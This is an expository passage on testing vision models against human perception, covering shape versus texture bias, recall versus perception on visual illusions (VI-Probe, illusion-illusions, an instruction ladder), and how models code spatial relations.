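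The better-known version appeared in 2019, and its procedure is described by Geirhos and colleagues, who reused its images and data for their work on error consistency. The experimenters used neural style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make images whose shape and texture came from different categories. Ten people and several networks each classified 1,280 of these images. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. The networks had been trained on the 1,000 narrower categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The experimenters therefore averaged the probabilities of related labels, such as all the breeds of dog, to get one figure for each broad category.

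The experiment also produced a widely used score. In *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations in Deep Neural Network*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez define it as the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. By this score, networks relied on texture much more than people did, although more recent models have come closer.

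Geirhos and colleagues calculated error consistency on these images and found that sixteen standard convolutional networks agreed with one another more than people did. The networks' errors therefore formed a pattern. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero, both on these images and on line drawings. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections designed to resemble the primate visual system, behaved much like a standard network. On ordinary photographs, however, people and networks were both about 96% accurate. The networks' way of classifying therefore worked well on photographs like those they were trained on, even though it also led them to label a cat an "elephant".

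A serious weakness of the shape-bias score is that it leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, reports results for images with only an outline and a conflicting texture to go on. Five leading networks were right about the shape in 35% of trials and about the texture in 27%, which gives a score of 35 / 62, or about 56%. People were right about the shape in 87% of trials and about the texture in 56%, which gives about 61%. The two scores are close, although people recognised far more of the shapes. The human score doesn't measure a preference, since the experimenters told participants which cue to name, but the comparison shows that the ratio reveals little about how well a viewer recognises shape.

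Researchers still disagree about whether convolutional networks are biased towards texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removes cues under controlled conditions instead of setting them against each other. On this test, models trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, while medical models relied more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks are texture-biased because of their architecture and that more data will not fix this. The differences between fields are hard to explain by architecture alone, because they suggest that training data strongly influences which cue a network uses.

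Part of the dispute may be about the word "shape", which can mean the curve of an ear or the arrangement of ears, body and tail. A network could rely heavily on the curves and ignore the arrangement, in which case each side would be partly right.

### Whole shapes

A study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and others at New York University, published in *iScience* in September 2026, tested the arrangement more directly. According to the news agency dpa, in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the team compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 altered pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were plain black silhouettes, while others showed a texture such as fur without an outline, or many small copies of an object packed together, which kept the details but not the overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all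 conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever the silhouette was the only cue. Networks trained on images together with text were closer to people overall, but lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

In a follow-up, the team filled outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still named the objects easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as "crossword puzzle", "window grille", "chain mail" or "nematode". The first three have a grid or mesh, so these answers are wrong about the object but describe the filling reasonably well. These errors are more informative than a low accuracy score because they suggest what the networks responded to. However, a network might still have detected the outline and given the crosses more weight in its answer.

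Visual anagrams remove the competing texture. Each anagram is a pair of images built from the same pieces, arranged to depict a different object in each image. A model that responded only to the pieces would give both images the same answer, so it could be right about at most one. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses these pairs to define a Configural Shape Score, which counts a pair as correct only when the model recognises both images.

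Across 86 networks, neither accuracy on ImageNet nor the older shape-bias score fully explained the new score. A network can therefore classify by shape rather than texture when the two conflict and still be poor at using the arrangement of parts. Networks with higher scores also did better on other tests that depend on shape, which is some evidence that the score measures a general ability and not just skill at anagrams. The main reservation is that the images came from a generative model, which could only produce the kinds of arrangement it had learned to draw, so they may cover a small part of what "whole shape" means.

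### From a pattern to a code

None of these measures can show by itself that a model has an orderly code for the property in question. For example, if two models answer "elephant" to every picture in a set where 20% of the pictures show elephants, both are right on the same 20%. Their expected agreement is 0.68 and their observed agreement is 1, so kappa is 1, the highest possible value. Kappa alone would suggest that the models share a sophisticated strategy, but a confusion matrix would show every answer in a single column.

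Agreement can also come from the test images or the training data. If some of the images are blurred, most viewers will fail on those, whatever their strategy. The sixteen networks that agreed so closely had all learned from ImageNet, so they could have picked up the same accidental regularities, such as a background that often goes with one label. A tester could separate the influence of data from that of architecture by training one architecture on several collections of images and several architectures on one collection. If models trained on the same collection agree more than models that share an architecture, the data is the more likely source. Shared training data could also explain why some adversarial images transfer from one model to another.

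Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different procedures but always return the same result, so nobody could tell them apart by their output alone.

People are very sensitive to how the parts of an object are arranged, but Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, found that the brain areas that respond to particular categories of object did not distinguish photographs of objects from synthesised images with similar features in scrambled positions. A person can therefore answer by shape even though one stage of their visual system represents objects more like textures. Similarly, a network that answers by texture may still contain information about shape.

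A stronger behavioural test is to predict misreadings on new images. The tester writes down the proposed code as a rule, fixes any adjustable numbers, and makes images that were not used to develop the rule. Before running the model, the tester records whether it should fail on each image and, if so, which wrong answer it should give. The set should include images on which the rule predicts success and images on which rival explanations predict a different result. The figures should also be unfamiliar, because the model may recall famous ones, which would require separate controls.

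One proposed rule for the silhouettes filled with crosses is that the filling determines the answer. If so, a cat filled with small circles should get a label that suits circles, and a butterfly with the same filling should get the same label. A network that merely tends to answer "chain mail" for any odd picture would keep giving that answer. If the effect depends on a repeated pattern, it should also weaken when the crosses are so large that only three or four fit inside the outline. The tester should compare the rule's success with that of a simple baseline, such as predicting the model's most common wrong answer every time. If the baseline is right on 30 of 50 new images and the rule on 32, the rule has explained very little.

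Two existing experiments come close to this kind of test for the idea that networks use local contours and ignore the whole shape. If they do, a tiny change to the edge of a silhouette could ruin recognition, and a large rearrangement could leave it intact. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* recounts work by Baker and colleagues in which minute serrations were added to the edges of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. The networks' accuracy fell below chance, while people were unaffected. *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape* (Baker and Elder, 2022) reports that networks were insensitive to rearrangements of animal silhouettes that preserved the local features, even after changes to the networks' training and architecture.

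If the networks were simply fragile, the rearrangement should have done more damage than the serrations, because it changes the picture far more. The serrations did more damage, so the two experiments together are considerably better evidence that the networks rely on local contours than either would be alone. The comparison would be better controlled if one team applied both changes to the same silhouettes, tested the same networks, and wrote down the expected errors beforehand.

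## Separating what a model sees from what it remembers

Testers learn very little when a model answers that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer figure are equal. Books and websites print this figure with its explanation, and a model trained on text and images from the internet has almost certainly encountered both, so it could answer correctly without comparing the lines.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested what models know about such figures by showing six classic illusions to five leading VLMs of that year. They asked for each illusion's name, the usual question about it and the correct answer, and all five models got everything right. The team then asked the usual question about altered versions in which the correct answer was the opposite. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal discs look unequal because of the circles around them, so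 in the altered version the discs really differed in size. On the altered versions, the models answered only 23.74% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Recall means answering from learned facts about a familiar figure instead of from the image shown. It is hard to detect because a model may know two facts about a figure like the Müller-Lyer lines: the lines are equal in length, and the one with the tails looks longer. Such a model can answer "equal" when asked about the lines themselves and "the one with the tails" when asked how they look. The first answer suggests that the model is immune to the illusion and the second that it sees as people do, but it can give both without looking closely at the picture.

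### Plain pictures reported as illusions

One way to detect when a model is relying on recall is to show it a picture that resembles a famous illusion but contains nothing deceptive. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew such counterparts, called illusion-illusions, for ten illusions. One had Müller-Lyer fins on shafts of very different lengths. Another was a grid with real grey blobs where people usually see illusory ones, and a third replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. He also made simpler controls for nine of the ten to check that a model could answer the question at all.

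Ullman tested eight models of the time and scored each answer 1 if it matched what a person would report and 0 if it didn't. For the real illusions, he accepted either the illusory answer or a remark that the figure was an illusion. The three strongest models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, did fairly well on the real illusions but treated most of the plain counterparts as illusions too. For the Müller-Lyer counterpart, this means saying that two clearly unequal lines only look unequal.

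The other five models seemed less easily misled, but they did poorly on everything. A model that always answers "the blue line" gets an illusion, its counterpart and its control all right if blue is the correct answer to all three, and all wrong if the correct answer is red. Over many figures it would score about half on each kind of picture, which could be mistaken for resistance to illusion-illusions.

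The wording of the question made a large difference. When Ullman began it with "In the following visual illusion", the three strongest models treated nearly all the plain counterparts as illusions and also did worse on the controls. The phrase is false for those pictures, so a model's answers might simply have followed the wording. The results for the neutral question are therefore better evidence of recall.

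Ullman concludes that the models probably answered the real illusions by matching them to similar pictures from training. This is plausible for the three strongest models, though the evidence is ten figures with one drawing of each. To his surprise, these models also described several of the controls as illusions. Recognizing a famous figure can't fully explain this. Two plain blocks and the question of which is brighter already have the format of an illusion test, and that format alone may have led the models to report an illusion.

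### VI-Probe

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (January 2026, later at CVPR 2026) turns this idea into a controlled test called VI-Probe, which covers 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. For each illusion, the test independently varies whether the inducer is present and whether the things being compared really differ. For the Müller-Lyer lines, this gives four kinds of image.

| Image | Fins | Lines | "Are the two lines of equal length?" |
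|---|---|---|---|
| Original illusion | Present | Equal | Yes |
| Altered illusion | Present | Unequal | No |
| Original control | Absent | Equal | Yes |
| Altered control | Absent | Unequal | No |

A model that fails on altered illusions may have recalled the usual answer, or it may be unable to detect the difference. The altered controls test how well it detects the same difference without fins to recognise. This comparison matters because the alterations come in ten strengths, and people don't reliably notice the weakest.

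The team also asked two opposite questions about every image, such as whether the lines are the same and whether they are different. Three measures summarise the pairs of answers:

- Polarity-Flip Consistency, or PFC, is the share of images for which the two answers are opposite, as they should be.
- Polarity-Flip Accuracy, or PFA, is the share for which both answers are correct.
- The Template Fixation Index, or TFI, is the share for which the model gives the same answer to both questions. It equals 1 − PFC.

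Exactly one of the two questions has the correct answer "yes", so a model that gives opposite answers is either right both times or wrong both times. PFC minus PFA is therefore the share of images that the model misreads consistently. GPT-5 had a PFC of 92.32% and a PFA of 61.24%, so it gave compatible but wrong answers for 31.08% of the images. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had a TFI of 46.82%, which means it gave the same answer to both questions almost half the time, and its answers are hard to interpret as a reading of the picture.

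A high PFC rules out a simple preference for "yes", but it doesn't show that a model used the image, since a model that treats every pair of lines as equal would score 100%. The accuracies that follow are all PFA, for which random guessing gives 25%, not 50%. A model that always treats the lines as equal gets 100% on the original images and 0% on the altered ones. Its average of 50% looks like guessing, even though its answers aren't random.

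### The illusion multiplier

To separate recall from weak sight, the team compares how far accuracy falls between original and altered illusions with how far it falls between original and altered controls. The illusion multiplier is

R = |A(original illusion) − A(altered illusion)| / (|A(original control) − A(altered control)| + 0.001)

where A is accuracy as a fraction and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% to 4.45% on illusions, a drop of 87.27 points, and from 96.55% to 52.24% on controls, a drop of 44.31. Its R is 87.27 / 44.31, or 1.97.

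The team takes R above 1 as a sign that memory overrides sight, R near 1 as competition between the two, and R below 1 as a limit of visual processing. These are some of its results for 15 models:

| Model | Illusions, original → altered | Controls, original → altered | R | The team's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% → 4.45% | 96.55% → 52.24% | 1.97 | Memory overrides sight |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% → 27.55% | 88.97% → 49.17% | 1.01 | Memory and sight compete |
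| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93% → 15.55% | 89.31% → 24.17% | 0.96 | Limited sight |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% → 50.66% | 83.79% → 61.55% | 0.23 | Relies on the current image |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% → 14.07% | 74.48% → 10.72% | 0.13 | Limited sight |

The evidence supports this interpretation of GPT-5's failure well. The model detected over half of the real differences without the inducers and almost none with them, so poor visual perception can't explain the failure. A human-like illusion can't explain it either, because GPT-5 judged the targets in the original figures to be equal.

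R is a poor guide to the other models. Qwen3-VL-32B and Claude Opus 4.1 have nearly the same R but different diagnoses. Limited sight is a reasonable diagnosis for the Qwen model, but the evidence is its 24.17% score on altered controls, which had no inducer to mislead it, rather than its R. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both have a low R, for opposite reasons. Haiku did well on the altered controls and slightly better on altered illusions than on originals, but R doesn't show this reversal because it takes the absolute value. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did badly on nearly everything except the original controls. The team describes its declines on illusions and controls as almost identical, but they were 8 and 64 points, and identical declines would have given an R of about 1.

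Averaging over illusions creates another problem. On the Müller-Lyer figure, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 100% to 3% with the fins but only to 88% without them, which gives an R of about 8, compared with about 2.2 for GPT-5. On the Ebbinghaus illusion, Opus fell from 100% to 0%, and from 100% to 80% on the controls. For these two famous figures, Opus seems to have relied on memory over sight at least as completely as GPT-5 did, and the "competition" appears only in the average over all 27 illusions.

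The size of R also depends on how good the controls are. If a model were equally accurate on both kinds of control and lost 50 percentage points on illusions, its R would be 0.5 / 0.001, or 500, a number set by the arbitrary constant 0.001. The four accuracies, reported separately for each illusion, are more informative than their ratio.

The team has a second argument for the difference between GPT-5 and Opus. As the alteration became stronger, Opus's accuracy on altered illusions rose from 22% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed between 0% and 5%. This suggests that Opus responded to the size of the difference and GPT-5 did not. However, accuracy on the altered controls fell over the same range, from about 70% to 20% for Opus and from 70% to 25% for GPT-5. A larger difference should be easier to see, so it isn't clear what the strength of the alteration measures, and the curves only weakly support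 either diagnosis.

In a simpler test, the models saw the fins without any lines and had to say whether the two lines were equal. Every time, GPT-5 answered as if they were equal. This may not be pure recall, because the fins still mark where the lines would end, and a model could compare those distances. The equivalent test for the Ebbinghaus illusion is a better test of recall, because it removes the discs to be compared and leaves only the surrounding circles. GPT-5 again gave the usual answer every time, and the three Claude models never did.

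Newer models have since replaced all of these. The diagnoses of the older models are now mainly of historical interest, but the four kinds of image are just as useful for testing the newer ones.

### Asking the model to ignore what it knows

A prompt can tell a model to look more carefully instead of relying on recall. Vo and colleagues found that asking models to double-check, or to rely only on details in the image, improved accuracy very little on their wider set of altered pictures. VI-Probe used a longer instruction, which asked the model to set aside its knowledge, weigh "equal" and "not equal" against the image, and answer from that comparison alone.

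With the instruction, GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions of size rose from 1.98% to 65.95%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 98.35% to 14.05%. The average of the two dropped from about 50% to 40%. The instruction made little difference on the controls, where accuracy stayed at 100% on the originals and rose from 59.92% to 65.37% on the altered ones. So the instruction did not simply make GPT-5 answer "different" more often regardless of the picture.

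The team interprets this as a switch from retrieving a stored answer to visual analysis. If so, the model was not comparing the lines themselves, because that would have given the right answers on the originals too. A viewer fooled by the illusions would make the same errors on the originals, as would a model that compared the overall width of the figures, including the fins. GPT-5 may also have taken an instruction to judge by "direct visual perception" as a question about how the lines look.

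Changing the picture may work better than changing the prompt. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a small sample of such images. The model answered 62.75% correctly without help, 72.55% with the best standard prompting method, and 98.41% when the team also removed or weakened the inducers, tailored the prompts and took a vote over five answers. But this editing also removes the conflict that the test needs.

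### The instruction ladder

Watanabe tested wording more systematically in his study of 25 illusions, published in November 2026. He made four drawings of each illusion in its normal, reversed and control versions, varying the colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 images. He then asked about every image at eight levels of an "instruction ladder", shown here for the Müller-Lyer figure:

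| Level | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false statement that one line is slightly longer, then the question of which looks longer |
| 0 | Only the question of which line looks longer |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | The question of which line is *actually* longer |
| 3 | The information that the figure is an illusion |
| 4 | The kind of illusion, here one of length |
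| 5 | The name of the illusion |
| 6 | The statement that the lines are the same length, then the question of which looks longer |

The question is about appearance at every level except level 2. With three phrasings of each level and sixteen repeats, there were 115,200 answers for each way of running a model. Watanabe ran Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with and without "thinking", a setting that lets the model reason before it answers, for a total of 460,800 answers.

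Simply counting illusion answers would be misleading. At level 6, for example, the prompt gives the true answer and adds "Even so", which invites the model to name one of the lines. Watanabe therefore uses two other measures. The first is for the 13 illusions where the model chooses between two sides:

D = n(illusion side) / [n(illusion side) + n(other side)]

The count includes both normal and reversed images but excludes "same" answers. Suppose a model always answers "top" when tested 100 times with the tails on the top line and 100 times with the tails on the bottom line. It chooses the illusion side in the first 100 trials and the other side in the second 100, so D is 100 / 200, or 0.5. If the model always chose the line with the tails, D would be 1.

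The cancellation is exact only if the model names a side equally often in both versions. If the model answered "top" to all 100 normal images but to only 50 reversed ones, and "same" to the rest, D would be 100 / 150, or 0.67, even though the model ignored the tails. Calculating D separately for each version and averaging the results avoids this. D is then 1 for the normal images and 0 for the reversed ones, so the average is again 0.5.

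D can also be based on very few answers. A model that answered "same" 197 times and chose the tails three times would have a D of 1. Watanabe counts an effect as driven by the image only if at least 10% of the answers name a side and the 95% confidence interval for D lies above 0.5.

The other 12 illusions have yes/no questions, such as whether the model sees a triangle. For these the measure is

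Δ = share of illusion answers on normal and reversed images − share on controls

A model that answers "yes" to every version of a figure has a Δ of 0.

### Müller-Lyer and Kanizsa

Sonnet had a D of 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer figure, both at the neutral level and when the prompt stated that the lines were equal. When Watanabe reversed the fins, Sonnet switched its choice of line. Haiku with thinking had a D of 0.84 and 0.81 at the same two levels, while Haiku without thinking stayed near chance. Models almost always answered "same" when the lines were equal and had no fins, and they picked the longer line when one was 10% longer. The position of the fins must therefore have influenced Sonnet's answers, so it could not have been recognising the figure and repeating one fixed answer.

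The Kanizsa figure gave nearly the opposite result. The models reported a triangle in 90–100% of their answers to the controls, whose notches face outwards. Sonnet reported a triangle less often for the real figure than for the controls (Δ at the neutral level was −0.45 with thinking and −0.37 without). Without the controls, a researcher might have taken the "yes" answers to the real figure as evidence of illusory contours. The control results suggest that the general look of the figure, three notched discs at the corners of a triangle, was enough to prompt the answer.

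Results were similar for three other figures. The models described the Fraser spiral's control as a spiral, although it consists of circles without the twisted pattern, and said that the controls for two motion illusions moved or shimmered. They gave such answers at least 94% of the time in every setting.

However, a Δ near 0 does not prove that the inducers have no effect. If a model answers "yes" to all the controls, it cannot answer "yes" more often to the illusions, so Δ cannot be positive. For the rotating snakes, the models said that the control rotated in at least 92% of their answers, so asking only whether the rings turn would have shown no effect. But Watanabe asked for the direction, and Sonnet with thinking gave the one predicted by the order of the light and dark segments almost every time (D = 0.99). Sonnet may have said that the figure moves because it recognised it, but it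 based the direction on the drawing.

Sonnet with thinking showed an effect driven by the image in 16 of the 25 illusions, even at level 6. Haiku without thinking showed one in 6 of the 25. The conclusion that "the model sees illusions" is therefore too general, because the same model can respond to the inducers in one figure and to the figure's overall appearance in another.

### Looks longer or is longer

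Only asking about the physical fact nearly eliminated illusion answers, which fell to 13% for Haiku without thinking, 3% for Haiku with thinking and less than 1% for Sonnet. When the question was about appearance, telling the models that the figure was an illusion, what kind it was or what it was called did not reduce illusion answers. Warning them not to be fooled did, but much less than asking about the physical fact. When the prompt stated the true answer, 71% to 89% of answers still followed the illusion.

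In all of Watanabe's images with fins, the lines were equal, so the models could have answered correctly by recalling the textbook answer, "the same". Their answers therefore don't show that they can measure the lines accurately when asked. The only real differences, of 10%, were in the controls, which had no fins for the models to recognise. This part of the experiment can't establish whether current models are better than GPT-5 at noticing a real difference between lines with fins, although they may well be. VI-Probe's altered illusions could be used to test this.

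The false statements at level −1 also tested whether words or images had more influence. On the control images, which had no inducers, Sonnet mostly followed the statement, and about 84% of its answers that named a side chose the one the prompt had described as longer, larger or lighter. On illusion images, between 81% and 87% of side answers across the settings went against the false statement and with the illusion. The illusion images therefore outweighed a statement that Sonnet otherwise tended to accept. The same result is only weak evidence of image influence for Haiku without thinking, because 69% of its side answers on the controls already contradicted the statement. It probably treated "even so" as a cue to do so.

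Answering "equal" about the lines' actual lengths and "the tails" about which line looks longer resembles human experience, because the lines still look unequal to people who have measured them. Watanabe points out that the models may instead have learned how people describe such figures. A model that had learned that outward fins make a line look longer could apply this rule to a new drawing, and its answer would follow the fins when they are reversed. It would also give the same answer about appearance after being told the true lengths, since the description of how the figure looks doesn't change. Tests with new drawings and reversed images can therefore rule out memory of a particular picture, but not a learned rule like this.

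He collected no human answers to these drawings either. He took the expected direction of each illusion from earlier research, and some of the drawings may produce a weaker or different effect in people. In one figure, a vertical line usually looks longer than a horizontal one, but the expected direction for the reversed version is uncertain.

### The bias towards reporting an illusion

A model's preference for one answer can look like recall. Wang and Wang's *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (March 2026) describes a strong tendency in VLMs to answer yes, the illusion holds. On yes/no questions based on VI-Probe, the models were nearly perfect on unaltered figures and well below chance on altered ones. "Yes" here usually means that the lines are equal or straight, so it is the physically correct answer to a genuine illusion. In Watanabe's experiment, the illusion answer instead names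 the line that *looks* longer, so the two studies can seem to contradict each other.

Wang and Wang suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the training data. Almost all pictures of illusions on the internet are genuine, rather than lookalikes with real differences. A model could therefore learn that lines in such figures are always equal, which would be right nearly every time outside a test. This hypothesis is plausible, but Wang and Wang did not test it by changing the training data. High accuracy when the answer is "yes" and low accuracy when it is "no" could also come from a bias toward answering "yes", which is why VI-Probe's opposite questions are useful. GPT-5's high PFC shows that it usually changed its answer when the question changed, so a bias toward "yes" alone can't explain its errors.

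Some of the models' intermediate steps support the idea that prior knowledge can outweigh visible evidence. Wang and Wang gave Gemini models tools for drawing on the image. When asked whether a line in the Hering illusion was straight, a model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place. The target line clearly curved away from the reference, yet the model often still answered that the target was straight. Tests inside the network are needed to determine whether the visual encoder registers such a difference.

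### What each control rules out

Testers can more easily separate the explanations for an answer to the Müller-Lyer figure if they work out in advance what each one predicts. The table below lists these predictions for the question of which line is actually longer, where the possible answers are "top", "bottom" and "same". In the last column the bottom shaft is 10% longer, but the tails still make the top figure wider overall.

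| How the model answers | Equal, tails on top | Equal, tails on bottom | Equal, no fins | Bottom longer, no fins | Bottom longer, tails on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the shafts | Same | Same | Same | Bottom | Bottom |
| Recalls that such lines are equal, and measures only when there are no fins | Same | Same | Same | Bottom | Same |
| Can't see a 10% difference | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
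| Compares overall width | Top | Bottom | Same | Bottom | Top |
| Prefers the word "top" | Top | Top | Top | Top | Top |

The famous figure alone, in the first column, can't separate the first three explanations. Reversing the fins rules out a preference for "top". Using lines that really differ in length, without fins, rules out poor sight, at least for differences of that size. Adding fins to such lines separates measurement from recall. If the question is yes or no, the tester also needs to ask the opposite question, to rule out a preference for "yes". New drawings make it unlikely that the model has memorised the image, and a few paraphrases of the question check whether a phrase such as "even so" suggested the answer.

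These controls are less decisive when the question is which line *looks* longer. Three kinds of model would then give much the same answers: one that has learned how people describe the figure, one that compares overall width, and one whose code for length includes whatever lies near the ends of the line. To separate them, the tester can measure the size of the effect by lengthening the line with the arrowheads until the model chooses each line equally often.

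Suppose both shafts start at 100 pixels, and one has tails that extend 15 pixels beyond each end. A model that compares overall width should reach the balance point when the other line is 130 pixels long. A model whose code for length is only partly affected by the tails might reach it at 110. The usual description of the illusion includes no number, so a model that relies on it has no particular reason to balance at either length, or to shift the balance point steadily as the tails grow.

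## Using confusions to infer how relations are coded

A model could measure every line in a picture correctly and still confuse a cat on a mat with a mat on a cat. The two pictures contain the same objects and the same relation, and differ only in which object is on top. Hafri and Firestone (2021), in *The Perception of Relations*, write the first as ON(cat, mat) and the second as ON(mat, cat). The order in the brackets shows each object's role. The first object is the figure, which rests on the second, the reference. The objects in these roles are called fillers.

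A code for the relation "on" has to represent it separately from the objects, so that the codes for a book on a table and cookies on a plate have something in common. It also has to bind each object to its role as either the figure or the reference.

Adding up codes for the objects doesn't distinguish a cat on a mat from a mat on a cat. Suppose a network represents a cat by the numbers (1, 2) and a mat by (3, 1), and represents a scene by the sum of its objects. Both scenes are then (4, 3), and adding another pair of numbers for "on" changes both by the same amount. Suppose the network also represents the roles, with (1, 2) for the figure and (2, 1) for the reference, and multiplies each object's numbers by the corresponding numbers for its role before adding. A cat on a mat is then (1, 4) + (6, 1) = (7, 5), while a mat on a cat is (3, 2) + (2, 2) = (5, 4).

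A network could also store a separate code for every whole scene. This would distinguish the two pictures, but the code for a cat on a mat would have nothing in common with the code for a book on a table, so the network would have to learn every new combination from scratch.

Each scheme should lead to different mistakes. A network that adds up codes for the objects should confuse the cat on the mat with the mat on the cat. One that codes "on" separately might occasionally confuse the cat on the mat with the book on the table. If a network has a separate code for each whole scene, there is no particular reason to expect either mistake.

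### A phone in a basket and a knife in a cup

In *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, Hafri, Bonner and colleagues (2024) used mistakes of this kind to study human vision. They photographed 11 pairs of household objects, such as a knife and a cup, once with the smaller object in the larger one and once with it on top. Each of 200 people recruited online memorised a target picture, then pressed one key whenever it appeared and another key for any other picture. The pictures appeared in a continuous stream, for 1,100 milliseconds each. Each person did 192 trials, half with an "in" picture as the target and half with an "on" picture. The researchers never mentioned relations in the instructions.

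The team excluded 31 people, mostly for poor performance or technical problems. The others answered in about half a second and were right on 98% of the non-target pictures, so false alarms were rare. But people looking for a phone in a basket pressed the target key more often for a knife in a cup than for a marker on a garbage can. The average difference was about a quarter of its standard deviation across participants (d = 0.27). Across the 11 object pairs, d was 1.05. People also took longer to reject pictures that shared the target's relation.

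Sharing the target's objects caused far more confusion. People responded wrongly to 41.67% of pictures that showed the same objects in the other relation, such as a knife on a cup when the target was a knife in a cup. The error rate was 1.23% for pictures that shared neither objects nor relation. The team left the same-object pictures out of the main comparison, but their high error rate shows that people hadn't discarded the objects and kept only the relation.

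Those pictures could also have encouraged participants to attend to "in" and "on", since they had to tell a knife in a cup from a knife on a cup. A second experiment, with 225 recruits, therefore removed those pictures, so participants could do the task just by recognising the objects. The effect persisted, with d = 0.16 across participants and 0.93 across object pairs. Asked afterwards to guess which categories the pictures fell into, only 15% of participants mentioned either relation, and the effect remained when those participants were excluded.

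Another possible explanation is that "in" pictures look alike, because a container hides part of what is inside it and long objects tend to stand upright in it. However, the proportion of the smaller object that was hidden did not predict the extra false alarms. In two further experiments, with 200 recruits each, the team distorted the pictures. One experiment stretched the objects like a rubber sheet until people could no longer recognise them, and the other cut the area around them into 36 squares and shuffled these. The effect of sharing a relation was close to zero for the stretched pictures (d = 0.006) and not significant for the shuffled ones (d = 0.13), and both effects were significantly smaller than the effect for intact pictures.

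This is good evidence that people register something about the arrangement that carries over to new objects. It is less certain that they register the relation "in" itself. Hafri and colleagues acknowledge that people may have sorted the pictures by whether one object partly hid another, which is also a relation.

The experiment provides much less evidence about roles. The smaller object was always the figure, so nobody saw a cup on a knife. A viewer who registered "knife, cup, in" without recording which was in which could have produced all the same results. Pictures of people provide better evidence. Hafri and Firestone review experiments in which viewers could tell who was acting on whom after seeing an image for less than a tenth of a second.

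### Crossing objects with relations

The same design can test a vision model, with an extra condition in which the objects swap roles. This requires objects that can plausibly swap, such as a book and a box. If the target is a book on a box, the other pictures could show the box on the book, the book in the box, a phone on a tin and a phone in a tin.

A model can't be rushed into making errors, so the tester needs another way to produce them. With an image encoder, the tester can take a second photograph of the target scene and count an error whenever a different scene's vector is closer to the target's than the second photograph's is. With a vision-language model, the tester can ask whether two pictures show the same objects in the same arrangement, adding enough blur or noise that the model sometimes answers wrongly.

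The percentages of wrong matches in this table are invented:

| Picture compared with "book on box" | Objects | Relation | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box on book | Same, roles swapped | Same | 40% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| Book in box | Same | Different | 40% | 15% | 15% | 2% |
| Phone on tin | Different | Same | 2% | 8% | 8% | 2% |
| Phone in tin | Different | Different | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

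Model A's errors depend only on the objects, so they provide no evidence of a code for the relation. Model B mistakes the phone on the tin for the target four times as often as it does the phone in the tin, which suggests that it codes "on" separately from the objects. But it also accepts the box on the book 40% of the time, so it doesn't seem to code which object has which role. Model C also confuses scenes that share "on", but it rejects most of the swapped scenes, as we would expect from a code with roles and fillers. Model D makes too few errors to show how it codes relations. It may have a separate code for each scene, or the pictures may be too easy.

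The difference between 8% and 2% is useful only if the phone on the tin doesn't resemble the target in some simpler way. The tester should choose photographs in which both phone pictures are about equally similar to the target, in their pixels and in the activity of an early layer of a network. Half the targets should be "in" scenes, so that a general preference for "on" pictures cancels out. The shuffled pictures are an especially useful control because many networks rely on local features, which shuffling largely preserves. If Model B still showed the 6-point difference on shuffled pictures, local features would be the likelier explanation. The test needs many different scenes because the human effect was small.

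### Swapped captions

Most work on vision models has tested whether they bind colours to shapes, and has used captions instead of a second picture. In an early example, *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), CLIP had to choose the correct caption for a computer-drawn scene from five options. With a single object, such as a red cube, it was right 92% of the time on the main set of test combinations. With two objects of different colours and shapes, its accuracy fell to 31%.

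That is close to the score of a model that detects every colour and shape but not which colour belongs to which shape. For a red cube beside a yellow sphere, the options included "red cube", "red sphere" and "yellow cube". All three name a colour and a shape that are in the picture, so such a model would choose among them at random and be right about a third of the time. Only 1.5% of CLIP's errors had both the colour and the shape wrong. However, CLIP scored only 7% on a smaller set of combinations, so its choices there must have been biased towards some captions rather than purely random.

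In the tests of spatial relations, CLIP was never right on scenes with a cylinder in front of a cube, though it never chose a caption with an object that wasn't there. Half its errors swapped the two objects in the caption, and the other half replaced the relation with its opposite. A fixed preference for the caption "cylinder behind cube" would produce exactly this pattern without any information about depth, and is a simpler explanation than a systematic reversal of front and behind. The correct caption was sometimes "cylinder in front of cube" and sometimes "cube behind cylinder", so always choosing "cylinder behind cube" would count as the wrong relation in the first case and as swapped objects in the second.

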